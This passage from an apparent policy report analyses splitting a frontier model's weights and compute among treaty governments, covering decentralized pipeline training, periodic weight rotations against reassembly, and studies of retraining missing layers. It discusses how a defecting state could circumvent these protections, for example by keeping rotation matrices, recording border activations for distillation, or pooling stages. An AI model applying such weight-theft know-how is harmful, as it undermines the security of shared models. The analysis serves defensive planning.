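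| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion tokens | Not given | Not given |

Node0, Pluralis's first public run, used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs over its lifetime. Pluralis's *What is Agora?* presents the company's latest run, Pluralis-13B, as a systems test. Pluralis-13B used far less text than the 8.6-billion-parameter run.

Pluralis-8B is the most useful of these as evidence because it ran long enough to produce a properly trained model. The run had seven stages and lasted 40 days, during which contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues found that it processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as Llama 3.1 8B did on a cluster of H100 GPUs, so the same training needs about 1.6 times as much computing power.

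The model also learned nearly as well as a reference model that Avraham and colleagues trained for about half as long on a central cluster. The reference model used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of slow and unreliable machines, but not any loss of quality that the compression may cause.

In the Pluralis-8B run, contributors' speed depended little on bandwidth once they had the minimum required. Speed fell by about 40% from the lowest latencies to the highest, but the high-latency machines also tended to have slower GPUs, so latency explains only part of the drop. A treaty project with matching chips and dedicated connections should lose less speed than this run did.

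*Orion-100B* describes a much larger model, but the run lasted only about two days before the developer stopped it to save money. The model's 16 stages ran on single A100 GPUs in five US data centres and processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, training on 2 trillion tokens, a common minimum for a model of this size, would take about seven years. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it shows that a 100-billion-parameter model can start learning when split this way. The 65% also appears to cover only the periods of active training. The machines spent another 18% of their time synchronising copies of the stages.

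These runs are still tiny next to those for the largest models. Meta used more than a thousand times as much computation for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as Pluralis did for its 8.6-billion-parameter model. The experience that governments would need may come from large companies instead. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Microsoft, Google and others are connecting data centres that could work together on one model, so they would not need to find 10 gigawatts of power in a single place. These data centres would resemble a treaty project's sites much more than Pluralis's home computers do, although one company would own all the sites used for a given model.

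Pipeline training also gives each government power over the schedule. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and the Pluralis-8B run slowed noticeably when one stage lost many of its machines. A government that wanted concessions could delay the training without openly leaving the project.

### How a divided run can still produce a full copy

Pluralis could have assembled the full model that it trained in its 8.6-billion-parameter run. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, and this was true of the outside contributors. But Pluralis ran all the machines for the first and last stages and four machines for each of the five stages between them. It also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps. Over 60,000 steps, that produced about 120 sets of files, each containing the whole model in pieces.

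Pluralis used central storage so that newcomers could download their stage and the company could recover from failures. Snewin also writes that the company wanted to be able to move checkpoints from its earlier run into ordinary software on a single cluster, for testing and further training. A treaty project would be tempted to store checkpoints centrally for the same reasons. Instead, each government would have to store the checkpoints for its own stage at home, and the partners would have to agree on which checkpoints belong together, because the stages would be useless if one country restored an older version than the others.

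The partners would also have to keep the model divided after the main training run. Developers usually train a model further on examples of good answers, and then reward it for solving problems. If the partners brought the model together for even a week of this work, they would create the full copy they had avoided during months of training. They can keep the model divided throughout, since this work uses the same forward and backward passes as the main run. The slowest part would probably be generating the long answers that the rewards depend on, though the sites can work on many answers at once.

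Researchers would find this arrangement frustrating. They often test a change to the model within an hour of thinking of it, but each test would need staff and machines in several countries. They could do much of their work on small models that they hold in full, and use the divided model only to confirm the results.

### Pieces taken at different times

Even if nobody ever has the whole model, someone might collect it one stage at a time. A government could have its own stage, a second that its spies stole last year, and a third from a disk that somebody failed to destroy. Pluralis's technique, Unextractable Protocol Models, alters the weights at intervals and is meant to make such a collection useless.

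Let V be the last weight matrix at site A and U the first at site B, and write the numbers entering V as a row h. Leaving out everything else in the model, the two sites calculate hVU. They then change their weights as follows:

1. They insert an identity matrix I between V and U. Multiplying by I changes nothing, so VU = VIU.
2. Site A draws a random invertible matrix T and writes I as T multiplied by its inverse, TT⁻¹.
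3. Site A multiplies T into its own weights, giving V′ = VT. It sends the pair of matrices to site B, which calculates U′ = T⁻¹U.
4. Both sites delete T and T⁻¹.
5. After an agreed time, they repeat the process with a new random matrix.

The output stays the same because V′U′ = VTT⁻¹U = VU. For example, let T have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its inverse then has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The table shows what happens to the input (3, 1).

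| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Site A's matrix | Rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) | Rows (−2, 1) and (−1, 0) |
| Site B's matrix | Rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0) |
| Activations at the border | (3, 7) | (−7, 3) |
| Output | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |

Someone who combines A's matrix from March with B's from June gets (4, −3) instead of (10, 7). Making the two compatible requires the matrix T. If the sites had changed their weights a hundred times between March and June, it would require the product of the hundred matrices used for those changes.

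In a language model, the sites have to adjust the skip connections as well as the two matrices at the border with each change. Skip connections carry activations past each calculation in a transformer layer and add them to the result. Adjusting them makes each stage depend on the matrices at both of its borders, so an attacker who wants a matching set has to collect every stage within three consecutive intervals between changes.

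This makes a great difference on a large, anonymous network. Suppose a model has ten stages with ten copies of each, an attacker controls 0.1% of all machines, and the weights change every 30 seconds. If the weights didn't change, an attacker who rejoined constantly for a year would almost certainly collect all ten stages. With the changes, the chance of collecting a matching set is less than one in a billion, according to Long and colleagues' formula.

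### What the experiments found

Long and colleagues first tested whether repeated changes damage a model. Computers round numbers, so each multiplication introduces a small error. To limit these errors, they mostly used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. They applied 10,000 changes to two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01.

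The errors eventually made the models unusable at the lower precisions that developers normally use to run them. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applying each change to that copy, and loading a rounded version onto the GPU. Changing the weights every 30 seconds used about 10% more GPU memory and slightly increased latency and traffic.

At that interval, 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days. A model that ran for a year would need about a million, which the researchers didn't test. Governments could change the weights much less often, since they wouldn't have strangers joining every minute. At one change per day, 10,000 changes would last 27 years, and the extra time would be negligible.

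The method also works during training, at least for small models. Three versions of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, learned equally well with and without orthogonal changes, and the changes added 1.6% to the training time. But Long and colleagues designed this version for optimisers that keep only one running average per weight, such as Muon. Pluralis trained its 8.6-billion-parameter model with AdamW, which keeps two, and its published settings don't list the changes. That model is the largest to be properly trained in pieces, but it is not evidence that this protection works at the same scale.

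The most important test measured how much training it takes to repair a set of mismatched pieces. Long and colleagues took the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, treated each layer as a separate stage, and combined layers from different times in training. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, which made it about as bad at predicting text as a new model with random weights. They then trained it on ordinary web text until its perplexity fell to 20. This took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the same model to that level from scratch.

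The 60% is a share of the cost of reaching a perplexity of 20, a modest target. It isn't a share of what Meta spent on the original model, so it doesn't measure how much training would restore the model's full ability. The researchers used one retraining method to get this figure, and a better method could lower it.

### What changes with only a few governments

A treaty project would have far fewer mismatches to repair than the experiment did. The experiment's Llama model has 16 layers, and all 15 boundaries between them were mismatched. A pipeline run by three countries has only two boundaries within the model, and the layers in each country's long block still work together. Returning the chosen token to the first country adds a third crossing but no mismatch, because a token has no hidden coordinates to change.

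Each boundary hides one matrix. In a model as wide as Kimi K3, that matrix has about 51 million numbers, compared with the 2.8 trillion weights the attacker would already have. Repairing two boundaries would therefore probably take much less than 60% of the original training, though Long and colleagues didn't test this. Putting more stages in each country wouldn't help against a state that seized them, because it would get all of that country's stages at once.

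The threshold for a successful attack also depends on whether the attacker is a state. Long and colleagues argue that individual attackers, or groups of them, very likely couldn't afford even 10% of the original training cost. For a model that cost several hundred million dollars to train, 10% is tens of millions, which most governments could afford. A state would care more about whether it had enough chips and how many months the work would take. The same concerns would apply to rebuilding a stage it never obtained, though it would start with even less.

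The assumption that sites delete the matrices is much harder to accept when governments run the sites. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that each attacker controls a tiny share of the machines. In a treaty project, every government permanently controls a whole stage and takes part in every change at that stage's borders, so it could keep the matrices. With daily changes, a year's matrices for one border would take up about 75 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which fits on a memory stick. The government could use them to convert any outdated copy of its neighbour's stage into one that matches its own stage.

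Sealed hardware could generate, apply and erase the matrices so that the operators never saw them. But a government that controlled the building would have years to examine that hardware. The simulations also ran on a single machine and left out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from details such as how long a calculation takes.

The changes don't protect against someone combining pieces from the same moment. If two governments pool their current stages, the stages fit together immediately. They also fit if a government seizes its own site and its spies copy a foreign stage the same day. Weekly changes would be riskier than hourly ones because they would leave more time to do this.

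The method would be more useful against former participants. If a country left the project and another took over its stage, the departing government could keep its old copy but wouldn't know the matrices used in later changes. An engineer's forgotten backup or a disk stolen during a move would also become harder to use over time. Reissuing Shamir shares has a similar effect, but this method leaves the attacker with nearly all of the weights.

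Related methods for disguising weights have a poor record. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several published schemes shared a weakness that let attackers obtain close substitutes for the protected models.

Changing the weights also can't make an old complete copy useless. The pieces of a full checkpoint all come from the same moment, so they still work together even after the partners change the running model. If the partners trained the model at one site before dividing it, any full copies saved then will keep working.

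## How much training replaces a missing part

A state that seizes one site can try to train replacements for the layers it lacks, even if no full copy of the model exists anywhere. Martic and colleagues often needed about 40% of the original training for full recovery, but they worked with small networks of the 2010s and replaced only one layer or block at a time. Experiments with language models give mixed results, and most of them spent less than 1% of the original training effort on repair. Nobody has published a test in which a very large model loses a third or half of its layers, although a split between two or three countries would leave each country missing at least that much.

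### Measuring the cost of completion

Martic and colleagues ask how much training an attacker who is missing some of a model's parameters needs to match the original model. They call this problem model completion, and they assume the attacker has everything else: the remaining parameters, the network's design and all the training data.

A state that seized a site might have less than that. In a pipeline, the first site needs the training text as input and the last site needs it to check the predictions, but a middle site handles only activations and gradients. A state that seized a middle site would therefore have to find its own text. It could easily get web text, but not the problem sets and expert answers that developers use late in training.

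Let ℓ₀ be the loss of the untrained network and ℓ* the best loss that it reached during training. A target somewhere between them is:

ℓ(α) = αℓ* + (1 − α)ℓ₀

With α = 1, the attacker has to match the original model. With α = 0.8, 80% of the original's progress is enough. Completion hardness is then:

H(α) = inf E[C′(ℓ(α)) / C(ℓ(α))], over all available retraining methods

C is the number of steps the original training took to reach the target, and C′ is the number retraining takes. E is the average over random variation between runs, and "inf" means the lowest value that any method achieves. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train the whole model from scratch.

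C also depends on the target, so the figures for partial recovery are easy to misread. Suppose the original training took 100 days but made 90% of its progress in the first 30. A hardness of 0.1 at α = 0.9 then means three days of retraining, because it is a tenth of those 30 days rather than of the full 100.

A language model that has made 90% of the progress in reducing loss can also be much worse at predicting text than the fully trained model. A model that guesses at random among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens has a loss of about 11.8. If training lowers this to 2.0, the target for α = 0.9 is 2.98. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would then be about 20 instead of 7.4. Long and colleagues used the same modest target for their 60% figure for mismatched layers.

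### Resetting one layer

Martic and colleagues trained five networks, reset one layer or a small block of layers to random values, and retrained them. Two of the networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three, A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA, are agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA moves around three-dimensional scenes.

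The table shows how the amount of retraining needed varied with the layer that was reset. It uses the median run and the faster of the two retraining methods applied to every network.

| Network | Cost of full recovery | Cost of 80% of the progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% |
| Rainbow, without its records | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, with its records | 39–52% | 26–35% |
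| IMPALA | 39–51% | Not given |

The number of missing parameters hardly affected how much training it took to replace them. Replacing A3C's first layer, which has only 0.6% of the network's parameters, took 66% of the original training, while replacing its largest layer, which has 93%, took 33%. Martic and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet, with about 7 million and 55 million parameters, and found no significant difference in hardness.

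The layer's position and type mattered more. In A3C, the retraining needed after a reset fell steadily from the first layer to the last. Later layers work on the first layer's output, so resetting the first layer disrupts all of them. The pattern was much weaker in AlexNet and Rainbow. ResNet50, which has skip connections, regained most of its performance much faster than AlexNet.

The 35% and 40% figures for full recovery may partly reflect when the learning rate was scheduled to drop. This rate controls how far each training step adjusts the weights. Training software usually lowers it at fixed points, and performance often improves sharply soon afterwards. Martic and colleagues lowered it at step 20,000 when they retrained ResNet50. The original training lasted 60,000 steps, and 35% of that is 21,000, so the network probably recovered at about the time of this change, whichever layer was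 missing. AlexNet fits the same pattern at about step 45,000. Lowering the rate earlier might have reduced the training needed for recovery.

This would also explain why the amount of training needed for full recovery varied so little between layers. Martic and colleagues describe all their figures as upper bounds.

The game-playing agents were usually harder to complete than the image classifiers because they produce their own training data. An agent that has lost a layer plays badly, so it no longer reaches the situations it most needs to learn from. One agent, Rainbow, keeps records of its last million moves and their results. When it kept the records from before the reset, the training needed for full recovery fell from about 70% to between 39% and 52%.

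Reasoning models may have a similar weakness. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to solve problems in many steps, and a model with missing layers can't produce good solutions to learn from. A state that had saved thousands of the complete model's solutions would be better off, much as Rainbow was with its records.

### Running a language model without some of its layers

A seizing state might first try to run the layers it has as a shorter model. This is more realistic than it sounds, because transformers also have skip connections, so each layer only adds a correction to the activations it receives:

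x(next) = x + f(x)

If f(x) is small, leaving out the layer changes little. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. It deleted blocks of layers whose input and output were similar, then used a small amount of training to repair the join between the layers on either side.

Researchers could remove up to about half of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers before its scores collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Retraining the model after the removal took a single GPU and at most 328 million tokens, about 0.02% of the 2 trillion that Meta originally used to train it. Other models' scores collapsed after smaller cuts, at about 35% of layers for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

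The repaired models were still worse than the originals in ways that MMLU scores didn't show. Their loss on ordinary web text rose in proportion to the number of layers removed. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store much of a model's knowledge and that the later ones matter more for reasoning.

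Other evidence suggests that this division is too simple. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early or middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Mathematical ability probably depends on layers throughout the model, so a government with any one part would have trouble restoring it.

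Later work put more effort into repairing mathematics, with limited success. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained each shortened model on answers written by the complete one. One version of Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out an answer, such as mathematics and programming.

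They then trained the shortened models specifically on GSM8K problems:

| Model | Complete | A quarter of the layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | Not given | 11.3% |

Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate a complete model. That is about 0.6% of the 15 trillion tokens originally used to train Llama. After some further training, Minitron kept 49% of the original score on GSM8K and 34% on a programming test. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence, because Minitron's developers chose the layers and training data differently.

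Long chains of reasoning are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its score on a mathematics competition for school students was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone, while its MMLU score fell only gradually. After losing one layer, a similar model often repeated the same doubt or deduction until it reached its output limit.

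Further training on 10,000 worked solutions helped but left Qwen3-8B far below its original performance, and the gap widened as the model reasoned longer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues don't rule out that retraining on a much larger scale would work.

These results are encouraging for the split, because much of the best models' value comes from reasoning over many steps. But all of these experiments left the model with fewer layers than it started with. A state with thousands of GPUs could replace the missing layers and train the new ones for far longer than in any of these experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of what a state could do in the first few days than of what it could do in a year.

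### Filling a gap from the layers on either side

Engineers who train models on unreliable machines face a milder version of the same problem, because they can lose a whole pipeline stage when a machine fails. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) proposes a method called CheckFree, which replaces the lost stage with a weighted average of the stages before and after it so that training can continue without a backup.

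In a test with a 500-million-parameter model, replacing a missing stage with the average of its neighbours' weights worked better than copying one neighbour, and both worked much better than restarting the stage with random weights. Neighbouring layers of a transformer do similar work, so their average is a reasonable substitute.

Blagoev and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model split into six stages, with frequent simulated failures that each removed a sixth of its layers. After 30,000 steps, it was only slightly worse than a model trained without failures, with a perplexity on web text of 17.59 compared with 16.07.

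The timings for the 500-million-parameter model allow a rough estimate of how much extra training each failure required. The model needed about 10,000 steps to reach a set loss without failures, and about 14,500 when failures had a 5% chance of occurring each hour. If the 5% applies to the pipeline as a whole, there were about 18 failures over the run, and each added about 250 steps, or 2.5% of the original training. If it applies to each stage separately, there were more failures and each added fewer steps.

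This is far below the 35–40% that Martic and colleagues measured, but the task was easier. Many of the failures happened early in training, when a stage had learned little, and the target was an ordinary loss for a small model. CheckFree also needs the stages on both sides of the missing one. Blagoev and colleagues say it can't recover two neighbouring stages that fail together, and the basic version can't replace the first or last stage.

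If three countries each ran one stage, a state that seized a single site would lack two of the three stages, and CheckFree would help it little. The method is more relevant to two governments that joined forces against the third. If they ran the first and last stages, they would have both neighbours of the missing stage, but a third of a finished model is a much larger gap than the method has been shown to fill.

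An extended version, CheckFree+, can also replace the first and last stages. For half of the training data, it swaps the order of the first two stages and of the last two, so that each learns to do some of its neighbour's work. The partners in a treaty project should avoid this because, although it would make training more reliable, it would teach one country's layers to stand in for another's.

### Early layers, late layers and gaps in every layer

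Which layers are withheld can matter more than how many. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a way for companies to run a model on a customer's own machines without giving the customer all of it. A few layers stay in protected hardware, and the rest of the model is readable. The researchers replaced the protected layers with randomly initialized ones and trained the result to imitate the complete model.

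They measured the rebuilt model's scores on 16 tests as a share of the original's:

| Model | First layer or two withheld | Last layer withheld | Whole model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21.9% | 77.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 86.5% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 73.7% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% | 88.9% | 22.4% |

For Llama 2 70B, withholding the first two of 80 layers protected the model as well as withholding everything. The rebuilt model scored almost nothing on mathematics and programming. Most of its points came from multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some, so the 22% doesn't mean it had a fifth of the original's ability. When only the last layer was missing, the rebuilt model regained most of the original's ability in every area.

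More data didn't change the pattern. With about ten times as many examples, the result for Llama 2 7B rose from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was missing, and from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was missing.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to how errors spread. An error in the first layer passes through all the others, while an error in the last layer affects only the output. In Llama 2 7B, withholding any one of roughly the first 13 layers gave strong protection, and withholding a later one gave less. They also prove that such a transition exists, but only for an infinitely deep network with attention and no feed-forward parts, so the experiments are the better evidence.

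The location of the transition varies between models. Phi-2 was well protected only when its first two layers were missing. For OPT-350M, a much smaller model, withholding the middle layers worked best. Partners would have to test their own model before deciding which layers to protect.

These experiments also used very little training. Llama 2 70B was trained on at most 78 million tokens, or 0.004% of its original training, so it isn't surprising that a model with random early layers did as badly as a completely random one. Starting from random layers probably hurt too, because they add noise to the activations, which deleted layers don't. This may be part of why Gromov and colleagues could remove 40 layers from a model in the same family and keep its MMLU scores. Huang and colleagues' results show that early layers are harder to replace than late ones, but they don't show that a state with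 a large budget would fail to replace them.

Together, these two studies suggest that a state that seized the early half of a model might be able to use it to answer factual questions long before it could rebuild the model's ability to reason. Gromov and colleagues found that many late layers are unnecessary for answering factual questions, but advise against removing the last one. Huang and colleagues found that the last layer can be replaced with little training. Nobody has tested combining the early half of a model with a new last layer.

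Martic and colleagues expected the gaps left by a tensor split to be easy to fill. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest test of this in *Taylor Unswift*, which introduces a way to disguise some of a model's weights. To check whether users could recover these weights by training, the researchers reset 1.31 billion of the roughly 8 billion parameters in Llama 3 8B, spread over all 32 layers, and then trained the damaged model to imitate the original.

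The attempt failed. Perplexity was about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original model, and in one example the model kept repeating a meaningless word. But the researchers trained the model on only 35,600 texts, once each, which is too little to settle whether Martic and colleagues were right. The result also gives no reason to trust a tensor split more than a pipeline split.

### Records of the complete model at work

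The state in these examples has only its own layers and some training data. A site that has been part of a working pipeline could have much more, because it handles the other sites' activations every day. Martic and colleagues didn't test what difference recorded activations would make.

Distillation from records of the activations at a border might take much less training than learning everything again from text, because the records contain far more information. Text shows which token came next. In a model as wide as Kimi K3, the records also contain 7,168 numbers per token about how the missing layers responded.

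In the two-site example, normal operation gives each site the data it would need to train a replacement for the other site's part. Site A can record the activations it sends and the tokens that come back. Site B can record each token it picks for an answer and the activations that site A then computes from it. Activations for a billion tokens would take up about 14 terabytes. At the earlier example's rate of 74,000 tokens per second, they would pass through a site in less than four hours.

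A middle site has access to much less information. It receives activations from one foreign stage and sends activations to another, but it doesn't have the corresponding text. It could try to reconstruct the text from the activations, as researchers have done in some cases, but this would introduce more error.

There is little evidence on how much records help. They made a large difference to Rainbow, but those were records of moves and results, not activations. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the attacker trained the replacements on the protected layers' outputs. With the first two layers of Llama 2 70B missing, the rebuilt model reached 22.4% of the original's scores, about the same as without those outputs. The test used only about 51,000 examples, so it may be weak evidence of what a government could do with billions of recorded tokens.

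Partners could forbid sites from storing activations and inspect the software for hidden copies, but a government planning to defect would have a strong reason to store them secretly. Changing the weights periodically wouldn't solve this, because the site could also store the matrices needed to reconcile activations recorded in different periods.

If the other governments stop cooperating after a seizure, the state can't make new records. It has only the records it saved beforehand and any answers its officials and companies received as ordinary users. A government that decided to defect a year in advance could therefore prepare much better than one that sent in troops during a sudden crisis.

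### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what was missing, how much training went into the repair, and what counted as success. The table compares them.

| Experiment | Missing part | Retraining, as a share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martic and colleagues, ResNet50 | One layer or block | About 35% | Full performance |
| Blagoev and colleagues, 500 million parameters | A sixth of the layers, repeatedly | Perhaps 2.5% or less per loss | Reached a modest target |
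| Shrestha and colleagues, Minitron | Half of the layers | 0.6% | Half of the original mathematics score |
| Gromov and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Up to about half of the layers, mostly late ones | 0.02% | General knowledge nearly intact, mathematics worse |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | First two layers | 0.004% | No better than losing the whole model |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Last layer | 0.004% | 78% of the original scores |
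| Wang, Chuang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | About 16% of the weights, in every layer | Below 0.001% | Unusable |

Most of the failures are at the bottom of the table, where researchers used the least compute. Those amounts were reasonable for the problems they were studying, such as a customer with a few GPUs trying to steal a model. A state that had seized a large data centre could use thousands of times as much, so a failure at 0.004% of the original training is weak evidence about what would happen at 10%.

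The amount of retraining needed also depends heavily on what the state wants the model to do. Factual question-answering survives heavy damage and recovers with little retraining. Mathematics and programming recover slowly, and long reasoning more slowly still. A government that wanted a model to translate or look up facts might be satisfied after a very short repair. One that wanted a model to carry out research or find flaws in software would need nearly all of the original performance, and might decide that training a new model was a better use of the chips.

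Larger models could be easier to complete, relative to the cost of training them. In Gromov and colleagues' tests, larger and deeper models generally tolerated more damage. Blagoev and colleagues also expect larger models to have more redundancy. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found a similar trend for missing data. They withheld particular skills from models during training, then taught the models those skills later using a small fraction of the data an untrained model would have needed. That fraction shrank as the models improved.

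Marosi and Antal studied withheld data, not withheld weights, so the comparison is loose. Their results still suggest that a capable partial model might relearn quickly once its remaining layers worked together again. But developers now train models on much more text per parameter than they used to. Gromov and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer redundant layers, which would make missing ones harder to replace.

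The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a model split between countries. A single site would be missing far more than one layer, which should increase the training needed to replace the missing part. Better methods, recorded activations and a willingness to accept less than full performance would all reduce it. The published evidence doesn't show whether the increase or the reductions would be larger.

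### Where to put the layers

The partners can still use these results to divide the model better. An equal split between two countries favors the one with the early half, because it already has the layers that are hardest to replace. Llama 2 70B's scores on knowledge tests held up with up to about half of its layers removed, so half of a model may be enough to answer many questions. A site that holds the first layers should have much less than half of the model, perhaps a third at most.

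With two sites, this could mean 25 layers at the first and 55 at the second, which would have most of the model but lack the early layers. With three sites, the middle one is the safest place for a large block because it lacks both ends of the model, handles no text directly, and has the least useful records.

Forethought's plan could guard against defection by the United States by placing the first 20 layers of an 80-layer model in one other country, the next 40 in the US, and the last 20 in a third country. The US would then host half of the model but not its beginning or end.

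A drawback of this arrangement is that the two smaller sites could combine their parts and lack only the middle half of the model. Gromov and colleagues mostly removed later layers than these, so their results don't show how well a model without its middle half would work, but it might be good enough for some purposes. The partners would have to decide whether they were more worried about the US acting alone or the other two acting together.

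However the model is divided, each country's layers should form one continuous block. If two countries held alternate layers, each would have the layers on both sides of every gap, which is what CheckFree relies on. Activations would also have to cross the border at every layer, making the model far too slow.

Developers might also be able to design models that are harder to complete. Martic and colleagues suggest searching automatically for network designs with high completion hardness, since software can measure it. The simplest step is to avoid training methods that make layers interchangeable or teach the model to work when some layers are missing. These methods help a model keep working through breakdowns, so without them the partners would depend more on backups of each stage.

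A threshold rule with plain shards would undo much of this work. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that even a small gap in the early layers could be troublesome. But under a 6-of-9 rule, only one of the 126 groups of five sites can lack any particular piece, so the partners couldn't keep the early layers from every such group.

### The experiment that nobody has published

To know how well a split protects a model, the partners would need to remove a third or half of the layers from a large, fully trained language model and measure how much retraining it takes to restore the original performance. They would have to test several missing parts, each with and without recorded activations, and keep retraining until the model reached that performance or they had shown that it couldn't. Researchers have done parts of this with small models or small budgets, but no published study has done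 it near the scale of the best current models.

The full test would be expensive. If completion takes 30% of the compute used in the original training, each measurement would use that much, and testing variations would require more. The partners could start with models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and see whether completion hardness rises or falls with size. They could publish how much compute completion took but not the methods, so that other governments could judge the protection without anyone getting help to defeat it.

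They would also need to measure performance on long tasks, because a test such as MMLU could make a badly damaged model look almost intact. They would have to repeat these measurements as retraining methods improved. A state that copies its layers today can keep them until someone finds a way to replace the rest with less training, although the model will lose value as newer ones overtake it.

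## What dividing the compute adds to dividing the weights

How long a state needs to replace missing layers depends on its chips as well as on completion hardness. Forethought proposes dividing the project's computing power between countries, with half of it in the US. This division does almost nothing to stop a state from running one copy of a model, because one copy needs very few chips. It can limit how many copies the state runs and how fast it retrains missing layers, but only if the project owns a large part of all the chips the state can reach.

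### Running one copy

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs with 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, so Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on ten of those GPUs. A state without the newest equipment could also fit the model on one rack, since NVIDIA's previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, has 20 terabytes.

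Larger models are coming, but they are not large enough to change this. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports Elon Musk's April 2026 announcement that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. At 8 bits, the weights of even the larger one would fill only half the memory of a current rack.

The partners could try giving each site only enough chips for its own stage. If three countries divided the 10-trillion-parameter model equally, each would need 12 of the current GPUs to hold its stage. A state that obtained the other two stages would need 35 to hold the whole model, and it could take the missing 23 from a university or a cloud company. A working site would probably already have enough memory for the whole model, since it needs far more for its users' caches than for the weights.

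A single rack is also easy to hide. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of the GPUs, or about 180 kilowatts per rack, so a modest industrial building could power one. If a state gets the complete weights by any route, the partners can't count on a shortage of chips to keep it from using them.

### Running many copies

A government that wanted to use the model across its armed forces or its whole economy would need far more than one rack. One rack could run Kimi K3 on about 690 tasks at once if each task needed 26 gigabytes of cache, the amount Llama 3.1 405B needs for a 50,000-token task. A million AI agents working at once would then need about 1,450 racks, or 105,000 GPUs, drawing about 260 megawatts. Newer models often have smaller caches, so the number of racks needed could be several times lower.

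Dividing the compute helps here. A state that seized half of those GPUs could run half a million agents, and one that seized a sixteenth could run about 60,000. But half a million capable agents may be enough for most of what a government would want, and the state could also use chips other than those it seized. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts the upper estimate of how many agents the world could soon run on cheap models at nearly 2 billion.

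Many of the chips for those agents are in the US. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. No single developer uses most of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

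Suppose the international project used 15% of the world's compute and placed half of that in the US. The American half would be 7.5% of the world total. Chips elsewhere in the US would make up roughly 65%, more than eight times as much. To use those chips, the US government would have to take them from their owners, which would be disruptive and might fail in court, but no foreign government could physically stop it. The siting rule would limit the US much more if the project used most of the world's AI chips.

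### Converting hardness into days

Retraining missing layers takes many chips for a long time, and the time is easy to estimate:

T = H × C / (N × p × u)

T is the time in seconds, H is the completion hardness, and C is the number of operations in the original training. N is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each chip can do per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice.

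A reasonable example for C is 5×10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. Suppose the project has 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, about the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they do 4×10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so the original training takes about 145 days. A state with all 100,000 chips would need about 58 days to replace the missing layers at a hardness of 40%, and about a day and a half at 1%.

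The time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. The table shows what different states could do, assuming the eight founders other than the US share the second half equally.

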